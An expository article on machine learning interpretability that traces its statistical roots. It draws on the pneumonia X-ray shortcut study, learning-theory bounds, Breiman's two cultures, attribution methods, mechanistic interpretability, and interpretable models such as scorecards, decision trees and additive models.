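# Interpretability of machine learning systems: its statistical roots, its methods and its use for safety

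## What interpretability asks, and the learning theory it uses

Interpretability is the part of machine learning research that tries to explain, in terms a person can check, what a learned model computes and why it produces its outputs. A learned model is a mathematical function with numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts, step by step, until the outputs agree well enough with known answers in a set of data. Engineers can read every setting in the trained function and still be unable to tell which properties of an input it responds to. This is a practical problem where people act on the outputs, as in medicine, lending and criminal justice.

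### Four questions about one model

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. They had 158,323 images from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, and Indiana University's. The network trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two systems, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

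A doctor might ask which regions of the X-ray drove the score for one patient. Someone in charge of the data might ask which training images made the network respond that way. An engineer might ask what the network computes between the image and the score, and another hospital might ask whether the network will perform as well on its own patients. Answering one of these questions may leave the others unanswered.

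Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2 per cent of the NIH images, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Zech and colleagues then trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right on 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Heatmaps, which colour each region of an image by its contribution to the output, highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the token would not have helped much, because on average about 36 of an image's 49 regions were each enough to identify the NIH with near certainty.

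Those heatmaps, however, come from the hospital-naming network, so they show that the images carry information about the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network relied on it. The team got better evidence by assembling training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and varying only how the pneumonia cases were split between the two. When the two systems had equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at the same hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. That pattern is hard to explain unless the networks used signs of the hospital, although the Indiana figures are rough because they rest on only 39 pneumonia cases. None of this describes the computation, which in this network involves 6,963,081 adjustable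 numbers.

### The parts of a network

A neural network consists of many small units called neurons. Each neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the activations of the one before, and the last produces a probability of pneumonia. The list of a layer's activations is a vector, or a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

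Most current language models use a design called the transformer. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and revises the vectors layer by layer until it can assign a probability to every possible next token. A typical layer contains ordinary neurons, which work on each position in the text separately, and attention heads, which move information between positions. For each position, an attention head computes how much to draw on each of the other positions, usually only the earlier ones, and adds in a mixture of their vectors in those proportions. The proportions are activations because they depend on the text, while the matrices used to compute them are weights.

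### Three kinds of interpretability

One way to answer questions about a model is to restrict its form from the start so that a person can follow the computation directly. A score that adds up points for five yes-or-no symptoms is an interpretable model in this sense. A post-hoc explanation, such as a heatmap, a ranking of inputs or a sentence of justification, is a description produced after training for a model that was not designed to be readable. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal parts and how they together produce its behaviour.

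In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) distinguished transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which may convey something useful without showing how it works. He observed that people's accounts of their own decisions are post-hoc explanations, since they reveal little about the brain's algorithms. He did not regard the division as absolute, but blurring it causes problems, and *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes review papers for consistently failing to separate explaining a black box from designing a model that needs no such explanation. A points score can be read directly, while a heatmap is separate from the model it explains and can misrepresent it. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how plausible it sounds. Findings in mechanistic interpretability can also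 be unfaithful, because they too are descriptions that researchers attach to a network afterwards.

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) divides the field by what an output is attributed to: the input features (the variables or pixels that go in), the training examples, or the model's internal components. A separate research community, with its own vocabulary, grew up around each. Zhang and colleagues argue that all three use much the same methods. One can cover a patch of an X-ray with a grey square and run the network again, drop one training image and retrain, or alter one neuron's activation. In each case, the change in the output serves as the attribution score. The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need, and retraining a network once for every training image is impractical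 at large scale.

### A word without an agreed definition

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but conceded that a formal definition of explanation remained elusive. Lipton thought the word covered several distinct ideas. Both papers are clearer about why people want interpretability. Lipton argues that people want it when the formal goal of training, accuracy on test data, does not match what matters in use. Doshi-Velez and Kim trace the demand to an incomplete statement of the problem, which they distinguish from uncertainty. Statistics can quantify the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but if nobody specified that a pneumonia detector must work without clues about the hospital, error bars will not reveal the omission.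 By the same reasoning, some systems need no explanation, either because their mistakes are harmless or because long use has tested them thoroughly. Aircraft collision avoidance is one of Doshi-Velez and Kim's examples.

Philosophers have replied in different ways. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, hold that neural networks are already explainable, because one can trace an input through every weight and activation to the output. Adding layers makes this explanation longer and harder to understand, but it is still an explanation. They argue that people can and do explain things they do not understand, so an account can be an explanation even if nobody can grasp it. Understanding, in their view, depends on the person, and interpretation means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability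 is an important problem in its own right, as Räz (2024) reports in *ML interpretability*. Räz himself asked why people find linear models and decision trees readable, and found that the reasons differ even for these simple models. In a linear model, the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, whereas a decision tree divides the range of inputs into boxes and gives one answer per box. In each case, he could say clearly what the understanding consists in.

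Researchers are still looking for a general definition of interpretability. Leblanc and Germain (2024), in *Interpretability in Machine Learning*, treat it as a property of a model for a given person on a given task. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) bases it on the model's form, but also considers whether the code is public and the training is documented. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes a mathematical definition and notes the opposing view that no universal one will ever exist. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) also attempts a formal theory, but treats the question of which conditions make a model interpretable as open. Räz's result suggests that the field can do without a general definition. The claim "this model is interpretable" is vague, but it becomes testable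 once somebody specifies who is supposed to understand what about the model.

### Risk, samples and capacity

The question whether a model will hold up on new cases has a far more settled theory. Statistical learning theory is the mathematics of when performance on a sample carries over to new data. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, set out its basic terms for classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. A loss function assigns a penalty to each output; the simplest gives 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The risk $R(h)$ of a classifier $h$ is its expected loss over the whole distribution of cases, and the empirical risk $\hat R(h)$ is its average loss on a sample of $n$ cases:

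$$R(h)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\ell(h(x),y)\big],\qquad \hat R(h)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

Here $D$ is the unknown distribution that the cases come from, $x$ an input, $y$ its correct label and $\ell$ the loss. The difference between risk and empirical risk is the generalization gap. Nobody can compute the risk directly, so judging a model by its empirical risk requires knowing how large the gap might be.

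For a single classifier, chosen before anyone looks at the sample, Hoeffding's inequality gives the answer:

$$P\big(|\hat R(h)-R(h)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the acceptable chance of error, and solving for the margin gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2n}$. With 1,000 test cases and 95 per cent confidence ($\delta=0.05$), the margin is about 0.043. A classifier that gets 12 per cent of the test cases wrong therefore has a risk between 7.7 and 16.3 per cent, at that confidence. *Testing for Overfitting* (2023) notes that any two of sample size, margin and confidence determine the third. A margin of 0.01 at the same confidence takes about 18,400 cases.

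Now suppose a team tries 1,000 classifiers on those 1,000 cases and keeps the best. The winner probably owes part of its score to luck. To cover this, one asks for the probability that *any* of $M$ classifiers strays by more than $\varepsilon$, which is at most the sum of the separate probabilities. This step is called the union bound, and it yields

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/\delta)}{2n}},$$

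or about 0.073 for $M=1{,}000$. Since $M$ enters only through its logarithm, a million candidates would raise the margin no further than 0.094. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the everyday practice of picking a model on a validation set is exactly this kind of learning from a short list.

The list of candidates must be fixed before the test. The proof needs the classifier's errors on the test cases to be independent of one another, and *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) ensures this by fixing the classifier first and drawing the test cases separately from the training data. The guarantee becomes much weaker if each new candidate depends on the scores of the earlier ones. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, Feldman and Hardt (2019) show that in the worst case for two-class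 problems, $k$ such rounds on $n$ test cases can produce a bias of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, so 1,000 rounds on 1,000 cases leave no useful guarantee. They also found little concrete evidence that reuse has done serious damage in popular benchmarks with many classes.

The set of functions from which a learning method picks one is its hypothesis class. For a neural network, the class contains every function that some setting of the weights can produce. Such classes are usually infinite, so instead of counting their members, the theory measures their capacity, which is how many different patterns the class can fit. The best-known measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but can never split four points in every way, so their VC dimension is three. Bounds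 that cover an infinite class can be very loose. For straight lines and 1,000 cases, the bound that *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) uses is about 0.46, but it holds even for a line fitted to those same cases, where the single-classifier formula does not automatically apply.

The classical bounds are useless for large networks. If a computer stores each of the pneumonia network's 6,963,081 parameters in 32 bits, the class is finite, and with roughly 108,000 training images the union-bound formula gives a margin of about 27 on an error rate that cannot exceed 1. Yet the network did well on new images from the same hospitals. A smaller class would tighten the margin, but it might not contain a good classifier.

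### The same-distribution assumption

All of these bounds assume that the sample and the new cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Zech and colleagues tested their combined network on 30,450 new images from the two hospital systems, enough to estimate an error rate to within 0.008 if the images were independent. The images were not quite independent, because the NIH collection holds 112,120 images of only 30,805 patients. The calculation does not apply to the Indiana images, which come from another distribution, and testing on ten times as many NIH and Mount Sinai images would not have changed that.

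Some developers repeated this mistake during the COVID-19 pandemic. *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* recounts that they trained models on X-rays of children and applied them to adults, and that the models ended up distinguishing children from adults instead of infected people from healthy ones. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* adds that developers often test on a subset of the population they trained on, which hides the weakness. A faithful account of what a model relies on could indicate which changes in the data are likely to make it fail, which a larger test set cannot do.

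### Estimates, estimands and identifiability

Statisticians call the quantity they want to know the estimand, and the number they calculate from data to approximate it the estimate. Risk is an estimand, and empirical risk is an estimate of it. The distinction matters when two people report different numbers under one name. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity. Both weights can be calculated correctly, because one estimates the association between vaccination and flu risk among people in general, and the other estimates it among people who are alike in those three respects.

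A quantity is identifiable if unlimited evidence of the available kind would determine its value. Suppose every Mount Sinai patient had pneumonia and no NIH patient did. A classifier that detects diseased lungs and one that detects the hospital would then give the same answer on every image, so a trained network's outputs on such images could not show which rule it follows. Its output on one X-ray of a healthy Mount Sinai patient could settle the question. More data of the same kind reduces sampling error, but making a quantity identifiable requires a different kind of evidence. Explanations of a model can suffer from sampling error or from a lack of identifiability. Two accounts of a network's internal computation may match its output on every input tested, and telling them apart may require changing an activation and observing the effect on the output.

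## From statistical modelling to the study of neural networks

For most of the twentieth century, the fitted models that people tried to interpret were usually regressions. A linear regression treats a response $y$, such as a salary, as a weighted sum of $M$ variables plus random noise:

$$y=b_0+\sum_{m=1}^{M}b_m x_m+\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the noise, and the coefficient $b_m$ is the change in $y$ that goes with a one-unit change in $x_m$ when the other variables stay fixed. The model looks easy to read because it has one number per variable, and many researchers treat its coefficients as facts about the world. In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), Leo Breiman recalled a study of sex discrimination in a university's salaries, in which a well-known statistician regressed salary on gender and 25 measures of academic performance. The coefficient on gender was significant at the 5 per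 cent level, meaning that a value at least that far from zero would occur less than one time in twenty if the true coefficient were zero. People accepted the result as strong evidence of discrimination.

The calculation is valid only if the linear equation describes how the salaries arose, and Breiman complained that researchers doing such studies rarely checked whether it did. He also asked what the significance level could mean when the sample was the entire faculty, with no larger population to draw conclusions about. He argued more generally that conclusions from a fitted model describe the model's mechanism and apply to nature only to the extent that the model resembles nature.

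A regression starts from an equation that somebody wrote down. Alan Turing expected machines that learn to be harder to understand. In his 1950 essay on machine intelligence, he remarked that the teacher of such a machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent (Bau, *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2024). Half a century later, Breiman argued that statisticians should accept some of this ignorance in return for better predictions.

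### Breiman's two cultures

Breiman pictured nature as a black box that turns inputs $x$ into responses $y$. Statisticians in what he called the data modelling culture fill the box with an equation, estimate its parameters, and check the fit with statistical tests and plots of the errors. Those in the algorithmic modelling culture treat the inside of the box as unknown, look for any function that predicts $y$ well, and judge it by its accuracy on data not used to fit it. Breiman estimated, without a survey, that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture and 2 per cent to the algorithmic one.

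Breiman had come to this view during thirteen years as a consultant. One of his projects, in the 1970s, was to forecast ozone levels in Los Angeles 12 hours ahead for the US Environmental Protection Agency. He had seven years of data on more than 450 weather variables, fitted large regressions to the first five years and tested them on the last two. The forecasts gave too many false alarms, and the project failed. He never got to repeat it with newer tools, so the failure is evidence against the regressions of the time but gives little indication of what would have worked.

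Another project for the agency went better. The task was to determine whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the weights of its fragments. Standard methods worked poorly because the number of measurements varied from one compound to the next. Breiman used chemical knowledge to write 1,500 yes-or-no questions that applied to a spectrum of any length, and used an algorithm to arrange them into a decision tree. Trained on 25,000 compounds and tested on 5,000, the tree was 95 per cent accurate both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the statistician first asked what the model for the data was.

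Breiman also doubted the checks that data modellers relied on. He simulated a regression problem with seven variables and made the true relationship less and less linear, and the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the departure was extreme. Many different models can pass such weak tests, which he called the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. For example, five variables can be chosen out of 30 in about 140,000 ways, and many of the resulting regressions may have errors within 1 per cent of the lowest but differ on which variables are important. Breiman found the same effect in the algorithmic culture, so it is not an argument for that culture over data modelling. He trained a small neural network 100 times on the same three-dimensional data, starting from different random weights, and got 32 distinct solutions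 of about equal accuracy.

### The replies

The journal printed several replies with Breiman's essay. David Cox, whose regression model for survival times had become standard in medicine, thought Breiman's account of mainstream statistics was partly a caricature. His main objection was that people often need predictions for conditions quite unlike those in the data. One of his examples was how American cancer rates would change if the medical use of X-rays were cut by 10 per cent. Held-out cases from the existing records cannot test such a prediction, because nobody had made the cut when those records were collected. Cox concluded that this kind of prediction becomes more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Breiman agreed, but he disagreed with Cox about where black-box methods belong. Cox had accepted them only for uses like short-term economic forecasting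 and flood warnings.

Bradley Efron wrote that the essay looked like an argument for "black boxes with lots of knobs to twiddle". He thought the predictive culture was much larger than 2 per cent, at least around Stanford, and that prediction alone was only occasionally enough. A post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but a doctor who predicts which hepatitis patients will die also wants to understand the disease. Efron also warned that researchers can easily put more effort into tuning an exciting new method than a dull old one, and then report that the new one performed better.

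Twenty years later, the statistician Robert Kass (2021), in *The Two Cultures*, largely sided with Cox and Efron. He found the same-distribution assumption behind held-out testing reasonable in much of business and technology but "staggeringly strange in most scientific settings", where researchers trust results that hold up across different experiments and instruments. He also thought that Breiman had set an impossible standard by expecting statistical models to represent real mechanisms, when most statisticians use them as approximations. The failure of the pneumonia network in Indiana supports Cox's and Kass's doubts about held-out testing, but it does not justify the salary study, whose readers had treated an approximation as a finding about discrimination.

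### Trees, curves and a network with two hidden neurons

The algorithmic methods that Breiman defended had spread from the mid-1980s, and some of them were easy to read. In 1984 he and three colleagues published CART, a procedure for growing decision trees from data. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani introduced generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each variable, in 1986. Breiman had already seen how readily people take to decision trees when he used one to analyse delays in criminal trials in Colorado and showed it to a group of the state's judges. One branch separated District N, where cases took longer. On his way out, Breiman heard a judge say he had always known that his colleagues there were dragging their feet. The judge had read the tree correctly, but the tree did not show why the cases were slow.

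Neural networks came back into use in the same years, thanks to a 1986 paper by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. It described backpropagation, a method for working out how to adjust every weight in a network. Bau points out that the three researchers were looking for a plausible model of the brain and had not designed their networks to be readable. But when they examined the weights of one small trained network, they found an algorithm they could follow. The network had to decide whether a row of six binary digits was symmetric about its middle, and it had only two neurons between input and output.

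For each of these neurons, the weights on mirror-image positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric row gave a sum of zero. Training had also given each neuron a negative constant, which kept it off unless the sum was positive enough to outweigh it. The sizes of the three weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible patterns on one side gave a different total, which only its mirror image on the other side could cancel. An asymmetric row therefore produced a non-zero sum, positive for one neuron and negative for the other, and the neuron with the positive sum switched on. The output neuron indicated symmetry only when both were off. This explains the network's answer to all 64 possible inputs, whereas no one could explain a network with millions of weights nearly as fully.

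### Asking which variables matter

Breiman's later work moved away from models that people could read. A random forest grows many decision trees on randomly altered versions of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It usually predicts better than a single tree, but it has too many trees for a person to follow. To measure how much the forest depended on a variable, Breiman shuffled that variable's values among cases that a tree had not trained on and recorded how much the error rose. He called this increase the variable's importance. Jerome Friedman derived a similar measure for boosting, which builds trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it.

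Breiman's main example was a set of records on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, which is used for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4 per cent, and its largest standardized coefficients were on variables 7 and 11. The random forest had an error rate of 12.3 per cent, and its most important variables were 12 and 17. A forest using either of those variables alone had an error rate of 14.3 per cent, and using both did no better because they were highly correlated. A Stanford doctor had earlier picked variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 as the important ones.

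Breiman concluded that the more accurate model gives more reliable information about nature, but the example supports this only weakly. The two error rates amount to about 27 and 19 mistakes among 155 patients, and the forest's low error does not by itself show that variables 12 and 17 matter in the disease. Efron had repeated the selection of variables on resampled versions of the same data and found that variable 12 or 17 appeared in 60 per cent of the runs and variable 19 in 59 per cent. He asked in what sense any of them was important. Bruce Hoadley, who built credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, replied that in his experience one could usually replace an accurate model that relied on a given variable with an equally accurate one that left it out. The variable would then be important in one model and irrelevant in the other. Breiman admitted that the question had puzzled him for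 years and that importance had no satisfactory theoretical definition.

### Deep networks and the wave of explanations

By the late 1990s the readable methods were losing ground as datasets grew. Bau gives the example of language modelling, where decision trees did worse than simple counts of word sequences. The bigger change came in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered AlexNet, a neural network with about 60 million parameters, in the ImageNet competition for recognizing objects in photographs. With five guesses per image, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Engineers now had strong reasons to use neural networks, although they had never needed to ask what the hidden neurons were doing.

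Most researchers responded with post-hoc explanations. Layer-wise relevance propagation (2015), LIME (2016), SHAP (2017) and Grad-CAM (2017) score the parts of an input by their contribution to an output. Counterfactual explanations, also proposed in 2017, describe a change to the input that would have produced a different output. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) write in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* that post-hoc methods make up most of the past decade's research on explainable machine learning.

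Money from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, helped the field. The agency drew up a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021. It wanted models that were easier to explain without a loss of accuracy, and explanations that would help users judge when to trust a system. Eleven teams worked on the models and their interfaces, while a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. The programme made "explainable AI" and its abbreviation XAI common names for the field, though Michael van Lent and colleagues had already used the phrase in 2004 for a military training game in which players could ask why computer-controlled soldiers had acted as they did.

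The new methods had the same problem as variable importance. Bordt and colleagues observe that attribution methods are all meant to identify the input features that matter for a prediction, yet often give very different results for the same prediction. They infer that the methods cannot all formalize the same idea. They view counterfactual explanations more favourably, because it is clear which question each one answers and that the answer applies to a single case.

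### Circuits and the name "mechanistic interpretability"

In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI began publishing studies of an image-recognition network under the heading of circuits. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams had read an algorithm off a network's weights by hand, and Olah's group took up the same task in a network with millions of weights. In one example, a neuron that responds to cars is connected to earlier neurons that respond to windows, car bodies and wheels. Its weights make it respond more to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. Olah later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where he and others extended the approach to transformers. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, credit researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic with popularising this kind of work, and describe its ultimate goal as translating trained weights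 into readable pseudocode or circuit diagrams.

Researchers usually credit Olah with coining the term "mechanistic interpretability", which distinguished the study of a network's internal algorithms from heatmaps and other methods that attribute its output to parts of the input. Researchers have disputed the field's boundaries ever since. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes defining the field by the kind of explanation it seeks, which must identify the causal processes inside the model and be open to refutation. A correlation between a neuron's activation and a property of the input would not be enough. This definition is stricter than common usage, since many people who say they work on mechanistic interpretability also publish such correlations.

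### Statisticians return to the field

Statisticians have recently begun to claim interpretability as part of their field. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (Fokoué, 2025) lists it among nine statistical pillars of artificial intelligence. Fokoué argues in part that a generalized linear model, such as logistic regression, has the same form as a one-layer neural network, and that a deep network stacks many such layers. Deep networks do have these statistical roots, but that does not make their weights readable. A coefficient in a logistic regression multiplies a variable that somebody chose and named, such as age, whereas a weight deep in a network multiplies the activation of a neuron whose meaning nobody specified.

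Bordt and colleagues argue that a post-hoc explanation summarises a complicated function in a short list of numbers, much as a mean or a median summarises a distribution in a single number. The explanation may also depend on a data distribution $\mathcal D$ and on the case $x$ to be explained, so it can be written $F(f,\mathcal D,x)$, where $F$ is the explanation method and $f$ is the model. SHAP scores fit this definition, but so do a model's risk and many measures of its fairness, so fitting it does not make a list of numbers useful. To show that the numbers are useful, a method's inventors have to say which question they answer, and Bordt and colleagues complain that papers on new methods seldom do. They expect mistakes even when the question is clear, since scientists regularly misread the p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true.

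Others have applied statistical ideas to the study of networks' internals. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, ask whether mechanistic explanations are identifiable. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) warns against trusting a single estimate of a circuit, because that estimate may be unstable. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should treat explanations as parameters, infer them from data and state the uncertainty.

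Maleki and colleagues, twelve authors mostly from statistics departments, compare the search for a circuit to a familiar statistical problem, selecting a few relevant variables from a very large number of candidates. They suggest that statisticians could supply a measure of how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit accounts for, similar to $R^2$, the share of the variation in a response that a regression explains. They also want corrections for multiple testing, because if someone screens 10,000 irrelevant neurons at the 5 per cent level, about 500 will pass by chance. Statisticians could also help infer how a network's parts interact from records of their activations and from experiments that disable some of them. They worry that many current findings rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which makes it easy to pick favourable cases.

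*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) sets out an order for such questions. Researchers would first ask which object in the network explains the behaviour and whether the network uses the information they found there. They would then work out each part's role and how the roles fit together, and finally check what stays the same across conditions, such as different random starting weights. Breiman's small network from 2001 would fail this last check, because 100 runs produced 32 different solutions.

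## Models simple enough to read

Instead of searching for circuits in a network that wasn't designed to be readable, a modeller can train an interpretable model. The oldest kinds are linear models with few variables, decision trees and sums of curves, all still used for tables of named variables.

### Sparse linear models and scorecards

A regression with 300 variables has the same form as one with five, but nobody can keep 300 coefficients in mind. Least squares, the usual fitting method, almost never sets a coefficient to exactly zero. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani published in 1996, does so by putting a price on every coefficient. It minimizes

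$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-b_0-\sum_{m}b_m x_{im}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_{m}|b_m|,$$

where $x_{im}$ is the value of variable $m$ for case $i$ and $\lambda$ is the price. A coefficient stays at zero unless moving it away from zero reduces the first term by more than $\lambda$ per unit. Raising $\lambda$ therefore removes variables, and modellers usually choose the value that predicts best on held-out cases. One reads the result like any other regression. Lipton's warning about the flu model still applies, because each coefficient depends on which other variables are present.

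A scorecard allows only small whole numbers as coefficients, so a doctor or loan officer can add up the points by hand. CURB-65, a card for pneumonia patients, gives one point each for confusion, raised urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. To turn points into a probability, a card can add a fixed offset to the total and apply the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ to the sum $s$. On an imaginary card with an offset of −4, three points give $s=-1$ and a risk of 27 per cent, and a fourth point raises the risk to 50 per cent.

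Making a scorecard by rounding the coefficients of a logistic regression to whole numbers can ruin the model. Four symptoms with coefficients of 0.4 would each round to zero, so a patient with all four would gain nothing instead of 1.6. Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin developed algorithms that instead search directly among whole-number scorecards for the one that best balances fit and brevity. This search is much harder than fitting a regression, because ordinary fitting methods rely on small adjustments that whole numbers do not allow.

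### Decision trees

CART builds a decision tree one yes-or-no question at a time, and chooses each question by how well it separates the classes. For two classes, it measures how mixed a group of cases is by the Gini impurity,

$$G=1-p^2-(1-p)^2=2p(1-p),$$

where $p$ is the share of positive cases. This is the probability that two random draws from the group belong to different classes.

A group of 100 patients, half of them positive, has an impurity of $G=2\times0.5\times0.5=0.50$. Suppose the question "Is the patient over 65?" splits them into two groups of 50, one with 40 positive cases and the other with 10. Each group has an impurity of $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$, so their average, weighted by size, is also 0.32. The question therefore reduces the impurity by 0.18. CART makes this calculation for every variable and every possible cut-off, keeps the question with the largest reduction,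 and repeats the process within each of the two groups.

If nothing stopped it, CART could keep splitting the data until nearly every training case had its own group. It therefore grows a large tree, then cuts back branches to minimize the tree's error plus a penalty for each final group. It sets the penalty by cross-validation, which means holding out each part of the data in turn and testing on it. A reader can trace a prediction by following the answers from the top of the tree. A tree four questions deep has at most 16 final groups.

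CART chooses the best next question, which may not lead to the best tree. Suppose a disease is present when a patient has exactly one of two symptoms, and all four combinations of symptoms are equally common. Splitting on either symptom first leaves two groups that are still half positive, so the impurity stays at 0.50 and CART measures no improvement. Yet a tree that uses both symptoms classifies every patient correctly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, points out that Breiman gave trees top marks for interpretability but only a B for prediction, and that he was grading trees built by CART. Newer algorithms can find accurate trees with few branches in seconds or minutes, and for some datasets can list all the good ones.

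### Additive models

A linear model forces the effect of every variable onto a straight line. Rudin knows of no model in criminal justice or healthcare for which a straight line in age would be appropriate. The risk of reoffending, for example, should fall with age and then level off. A generalized additive model replaces each line with a curve $f_m$:

$$g\big(\mathbb{E}[y]\big)=b_0+\sum_{m}f_m(x_m).$$

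For a numerical response, $g$ leaves the expected value as it is. For a yes-or-no outcome, it converts the probability $p$ into log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

Hastie and Tibshirani fitted these models by backfitting. For a numerical response, the procedure starts with $b_0$ at the average and every curve flat at zero. It takes one variable, subtracts $b_0$ and the current contributions of the other curves from each response, and fits a smooth curve to what is left. If the average hospital stay is six days, a patient of 80 stayed for 11, and the blood-pressure curve currently adds one day for that patient, the age curve is fitted to the remaining four days. The procedure then moves to the next variable and keeps cycling through the variables until the curves stop changing. Yes-or-no outcomes require a version of this cycle on the log-odds scale.

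The fitted model is a set of graphs, one per variable, and a prediction is the sum of the graphs' heights at the input's values, plus $b_0$. A reader can check each graph separately because the contribution of one variable never depends on the value of another. For the same reason, the model cannot represent an effect that exists only when variables combine, such as the danger of a drug that harms only the elderly. Some versions add terms for a few pairs of variables, and a modeller can still plot each of these terms as a coloured grid.

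### The pneumonia model and asthma

In the 1990s, American researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, hoping that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate, but another program, which learned readable rules from the same data, learned a rule that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals often sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home could have denied these patients the treatment that had lowered their risk.

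The group could have corrected the neural network for asthma, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Rich Caruana, who had trained the network, and his colleagues fitted an additive model with some pairwise terms to the records of 14,199 patients. The asthma term again lowered the predicted risk, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The model was about as accurate as the black-box methods they compared it with.

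By reading the model, researchers could find the three terms, ask doctors about them, and correct them by hand. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma effect, because those patients received the same care. Deleting the asthma column and refitting might not have removed the effect, since other variables, such as asthma drugs, could have taken its place. But the graphs showed only the pattern, and the reason for it came from people who knew how the hospitals worked. A misleading curve that looked medically sensible would probably have passed the same inspection.

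### Description length and risk

Short models also have an advantage in statistical learning theory. Suppose that, before seeing the data, someone fixes a code that writes every model as a string of bits, and that no model's string is the beginning of another's. If $b$ is the length of a model's string, then the sum of $2^{-b}$ over all models is at most 1.

The union bound shared the acceptable chance of error, $\delta$, equally among a finite list of classifiers. Here a model of $b$ bits receives the share $\delta 2^{-b}$, so short models get more of it than long ones. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the risk of any one model exceeds its empirical risk by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to the model's share and solving for $\varepsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the code satisfies

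$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The bound covers all the models at once, so a modeller can choose one using the same $n$ cases, without a separate test set.

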